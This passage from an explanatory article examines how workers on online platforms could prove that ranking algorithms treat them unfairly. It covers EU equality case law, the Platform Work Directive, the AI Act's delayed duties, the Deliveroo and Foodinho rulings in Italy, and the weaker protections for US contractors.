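|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 400 | 30% | 10% | 12 |
| April, if demand fell | 200 | 30% | 10% | 6 |
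| April, if the ranking moved her down | 400 | 15% | 10% | 6 |
| April, if she blocked out her evenings | 400 | 15% | 10% | 6 |
| April, if clients liked her profile less | 400 | 30% | 5% | 6 |

The translator sees only the last column of the table. Wang points out that each explanation means something different to a regulator. Even someone with all the figures in the table couldn't tell whether the translator was ranked lower or had a fuller calendar, because either one halves the share of searches that show her.

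### Which records would settle it?

Wang argues that useful records would link changes in a worker's eligibility or rank to dates, job categories and the work available at the time. The translator's records would look roughly like this.

| Record | What it would help establish |
|---|---|
| Searches and jobs in her field, by date | Whether demand fell |
| Her calendar, settings, profile edits and declined offers | Whether she became less available |
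| Each filter that excluded her, and who set it | Whether a platform rule or a client's choice removed her |
| Her score and position in each list | Whether the ranking moved her down |
| Dates when the platform changed the ranking or retrained the model | Whether the drop followed a change by the platform |
| Profile views and invitations each time she appeared | Whether clients who saw her chose her less often |
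| The same records for similar workers, with their gender or race | Whether one group lost more than another |

A worker may have her own calendar, but the platform holds nearly all the other evidence. If its records show that clients chose her less often, the reason could still be prejudice, either the clients' own or that of earlier customers who rated her.

The last row matters most for a discrimination claim, because one worker's records rarely prove anything about a group. Suppose the software shows men in 30% of relevant searches and equally qualified women in 24%. In 100 searches, a woman would appear about 24 times instead of 30, but a worker with a true rate of 30% would appear 24 times or fewer about one time in nine by chance. If 50 women pooled their records, they would have about 1,200 appearances in 5,000 searches instead of 1,500, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.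 Real data would be less clear, since workers differ and one worker's searches resemble each other, but pooling would still help.

Privacy International's *Transparency and explainability for algorithmic decisions at work* (2026) recommends that platforms keep a public register of every algorithm that affects how workers get work. The campaign group wants platforms to disclose each algorithm's training data, the sources of its inputs and how much each input counts. If a model is too complicated to describe this way, the platform might publish examples of similar inputs that led to different outputs. The register would show how the ranking works in general, but the translator would still need her own records to find out what happened in April.

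### When the company has to explain itself

EU equality law makes discrimination somewhat easier to prove. Once a worker establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the company has to prove that it didn't discriminate. In the 1989 *Danfoss* case, a Danish employer paid supplements under a system that staff couldn't understand. The EU's Court of Justice held that if women earned less on average under such a system, the employer had to show that the system was fair.

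The same reasoning could apply to a ranking that nobody outside the company understands. But the union in *Danfoss* had average pay figures for men and women, and platform workers seldom have anything similar. In *Meister* (2012), the court held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. But it allowed judges to take into account a company's refusal to disclose any information.

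These rules can also protect self-employed people. In *J.K. v TP* (2023), the court applied them to a freelance video editor who said a Polish broadcaster had stopped giving him work because of his sexual orientation.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, entitles workers to more information about the software. Its rules on algorithms cover employees and self-employed people who work in the EU through a platform, wherever the company is based. They cover a translator in Spain who uses an American platform, but not a Toloka worker in Venezuela, even if her client is in Madrid.

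The rules cover software that makes or supports decisions that significantly affect workers, including decisions about access to jobs. They can therefore cover a ranking even if a client makes the final choice.

**Transparency.** Platforms must tell workers which main factors the software uses, how important each is, and how a worker's data or behaviour influences the result. They must do this by the first working day, before any change that affects how work is organised, and whenever a worker asks. This goes further than the unweighted lists of factors that most platforms publish now. But a worker who learns that response speed counts for more than price still can't tell whether her slow replies moved her from 8th place to 30th.

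The directive's rules on human oversight require platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it, which can include changing the software or switching it off. Workers can ask for the results. These evaluations are the closest the directive comes to requiring the missing audits of job recommendations. However, platforms evaluate themselves, and the directive doesn't specify a measure of fairness, so a company could choose one that misses a gap between groups of workers.

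**Review.** Workers can ask the platform to explain an automated decision and then to review it. The platform must answer the review request in writing within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. Only a human may decide to suspend or close an account, or make any other decision that causes equivalent harm.

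The right to a review works best when a worker can challenge a single decision, such as a suspension. A worker who slips down the list over hundreds of searches has no such decision to challenge, and Wang notes that this makes it hard to prove anything. Courts may have to decide whether each ranking counts as a decision, and whether falling to page 31 harms a worker as much as a suspension does.

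Other parts of the directive would help workers gather evidence. Platforms must give them a private way to contact each other, which would let men and women compare the jobs they see. Unions and similar organisations can bring cases on workers' behalf. During a case, courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Workers can also take their ratings and reviews to another platform. This might ease the cold start problem, although the directive doesn't oblige the new platform to count them.

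One rule bars platforms from using these systems to infer a worker's race, ethnicity, disability or several other characteristics, which could make bias harder to measure. The rule should stop platforms from deliberately guessing race to rank people, but it also seems to rule out using guessed race to correct a biased ranking. It might allow a separate audit that guesses race but never affects the ranking. Gender is not on the list, so platforms have more freedom to check for gaps between men and women than between ethnic groups.

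### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count published by Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* and cited by Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

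In the other 23 countries, the delay matters because a worker generally can't rely on a directive against a private company until national law includes it. Courts there should still interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can. On the day of the deadline, the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Countries that remain late can face fines. Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in adopting a directive on whistle-blowers (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

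Workers in those countries still have rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lets people request the data a company holds on them. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work, according to *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026). Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

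### Workers who count as businesses

The directive's right to an explanation and review excludes "business users", a category from the EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019. Business users are people who offer goods or services to consumers through a platform as part of their trade or profession. This probably includes a self-employed furniture assembler who works for households, but not a translator who works only for companies. Business users keep the directive's other protections, including transparency and human oversight.

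Instead of the review, they can use the 2019 regulation. It requires platforms to publish the main factors in their rankings and explain why some matter more than others. All but small platforms must also have a complaints procedure and handle complaints within a reasonable time, but the regulation doesn't set a two-week limit. Platforms can withhold details that would let people manipulate the ranking, so a furniture assembler may get a general explanation without learning why her own position changed.

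This fallback might disappear because the European Commission has proposed repealing the regulation as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, summarized in the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. Göhsl (2026) warns in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that another EU law, the Digital Markets Act, relies on the regulation's definitions. The Platform Work Directive also relies on the regulation for its definition of a business user. If lawmakers repealed the regulation without replacing its protections, furniture assemblers could remain excluded from the directive's review and also lose the complaints procedure.

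The package would also change the GDPR. Turki describes a study by the European Trade Union Institute that concluded the changes would weaken workers' data rights. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *Digital Omnibus*, an undated article by the Swedish employers' association Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that negotiations in the European Parliament had paused because of disagreements within its largest political group.

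### The AI Act now applies later

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. At work, these include software for recruiting or selecting people, and software that allocates tasks based on a person's behaviour or traits. The category also covers access to self-employment, so it probably includes freelance rankings, though probably not an open list sorted only by date.

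These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a separate "omnibus" law already in force, postponed them to 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that the new date covers the employment uses, but notes that not every AI system used in employment is high-risk.

Developers of high-risk systems will have to check their training data for bias and make the systems automatically log what they do. These logs could include several of the records the translator needs, if she or a court can get access to them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that existing systems have a grace period. A ranking that a platform launches before the deadline may therefore escape these duties for longer, provided the platform doesn't substantially redesign it.

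The same law widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Platforms will have to work out how this fits with the directive's ban on inferring race.

### Deliveroo's booking system

Two sets of decisions in Italy show how a case can succeed without full access to the algorithm. Until November 2020, Deliveroo's riders there booked their shifts a week ahead. Riders with the best statistics could book from 11 a.m. on Monday, while others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left. The statistics measured how often riders worked at the busiest times and how often they missed a booked shift or cancelled it late.

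Three trade unions challenged the rule on missed shifts. A rider who went on strike without cancelling a day in advance lost points, just like one who didn't turn up. On 31 December 2020, a court in Bologna found that this was indirect discrimination, which occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. Riders who took part in union action were a protected group because Italian law treats union membership and activity as a form of personal belief.

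Deliveroo disputed how much an absence affected a rider's access to shifts, but it weakened its defence by not disclosing to the court how the software calculated the statistics. The court also noted that Deliveroo already made exceptions for some accidents and technical faults. The company could therefore take the reason for an absence into account when it wanted to.

The court ordered Deliveroo to pay the unions €50,000 and publish the decision. It did not need to order a new booking system, because Deliveroo had already dropped the old one. The case didn't concern gender or race, but its reasoning could be relevant to cases that do. Simet and Bacciarelli note that riders also lost access to shifts if they missed work through illness. A rule that treats all absences alike could disadvantage disabled workers, or mothers whose children are often ill.

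### Foodinho's excellence score

Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, gave each rider an "excellence score" that determined who could book shifts first. The score combined ratings from customers and restaurants with measures such as how many orders a rider delivered and whether she worked at busy times.

In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho €2.6 million in a case that affected about 19,000 riders. It found that the company had not properly explained the system to riders, had not ensured that the results were accurate and fair, and had not given riders a way to have a human reconsider a decision. It ordered Foodinho to fix these problems and to prevent discriminatory use of the ratings.

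The authority found that Foodinho had breached the GDPR by running a system with a clear risk of discrimination without the required safeguards. Such a breach is much easier to prove than a gap in scores between groups, and the authority didn't establish whether there was one. In 2024, the authority fined Foodinho another €5 million, in a case involving more than 35,000 riders, and again ordered changes to its automated decisions.

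The unions could challenge a rule that riders already knew about, and the authority could demand documents, so no individual rider had to reconstruct a ranking in either company's case. A freelancer who suspects that a hidden model ranks women lower has neither advantage unless a union, regulator or court takes up her case.

### Why US contractors have less protection

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination, protects employees and people applying to become employees. The federal laws on age and disability discrimination in employment are similarly limited. Most crowd work platforms treat workers as independent contractors. That label isn't decisive, because courts look at the actual relationship, especially how much control a company has over the work. But a freelancer who chooses her own hours, clients and prices will struggle to show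 that she is the platform's employee.

Kim (2020) argues in *Manipulating Opportunity* that Title VII may still cover companies that match workers with employers, either as employment agencies or for interfering with someone's chance of a job elsewhere. This argument is more likely to succeed against job boards than crowd work platforms, since a client who hires a freelancer for one project usually isn't offering employment.

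A federal law of 1866, known as Section 1981, protects contractors because it gives people of every race the same right to make contracts. It doesn't cover discrimination by sex, age or disability. The worker must prove that the discrimination was intentional. Since a 2020 Supreme Court decision involving Comcast, she must also prove that she would have got the contract if not for her race. Section 1981 would therefore offer little help against unintended bias from a proxy such as evening work.

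Some state and local laws go further. New York City's human rights law protects freelancers and independent contractors, covers many characteristics besides race, and allows claims based on unequal effects.

### Claims based on unequal effects

US lawyers call a claim based on unequal effects a disparate impact claim. The Supreme Court accepted such claims under Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote them into the law in 1991. If a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group, the employer has to show that it is job-related and necessary for the business. This approach suits claims about biased software because the worker doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

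The federal government has largely stopped bringing these cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give them low priority, and that September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its open complaints of this kind. A presidential order can't repeal a statute, so employees and applicants can still sue, but they have to find the evidence and pay for the case themselves. Most contractors can't bring such claims under federal employment law.

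The case closest to job recommendations is *Mobley v. Workday*, about software that screens applicants for many employers. The plaintiffs claim that the software disadvantages people over 40. In May 2025, a federal judge let that claim go ahead on behalf of applicants across the country, without deciding whether it was true. She had previously accepted that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, a theory that again requires an employer.

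Kim concludes that lawsuits are a poor way to prevent this kind of discrimination because workers struggle to detect and prove it. She would rather have regulators check that the systems are fair. Regulators could compare thousands of workers at once, which no single claimant can do, but they would need the political support that US enforcement of disparate impact has recently lost.

### A global convention without ratifications

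The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted its first convention on platform work in June 2026. The negotiations covered online piecework as well as taxis, deliveries and care. Before the final round, Simet and Bacciarelli called for a right to understand and challenge algorithmic decisions about pay, ratings and access to work in *AI Runs the Global Gig Economy* (2026). They warned that some governments wanted to promise transparency without giving workers real power to challenge those decisions.

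The ILO convention binds only the countries that ratify it, and by early November 2026 none had, according to Wang. Ratification could matter most to crowd workers outside the EU and the United States, such as the Toloka workers in Latin America. Even after ratifying it, a worker's government might struggle to enforce the rules against a platform with no office or assets in the country.
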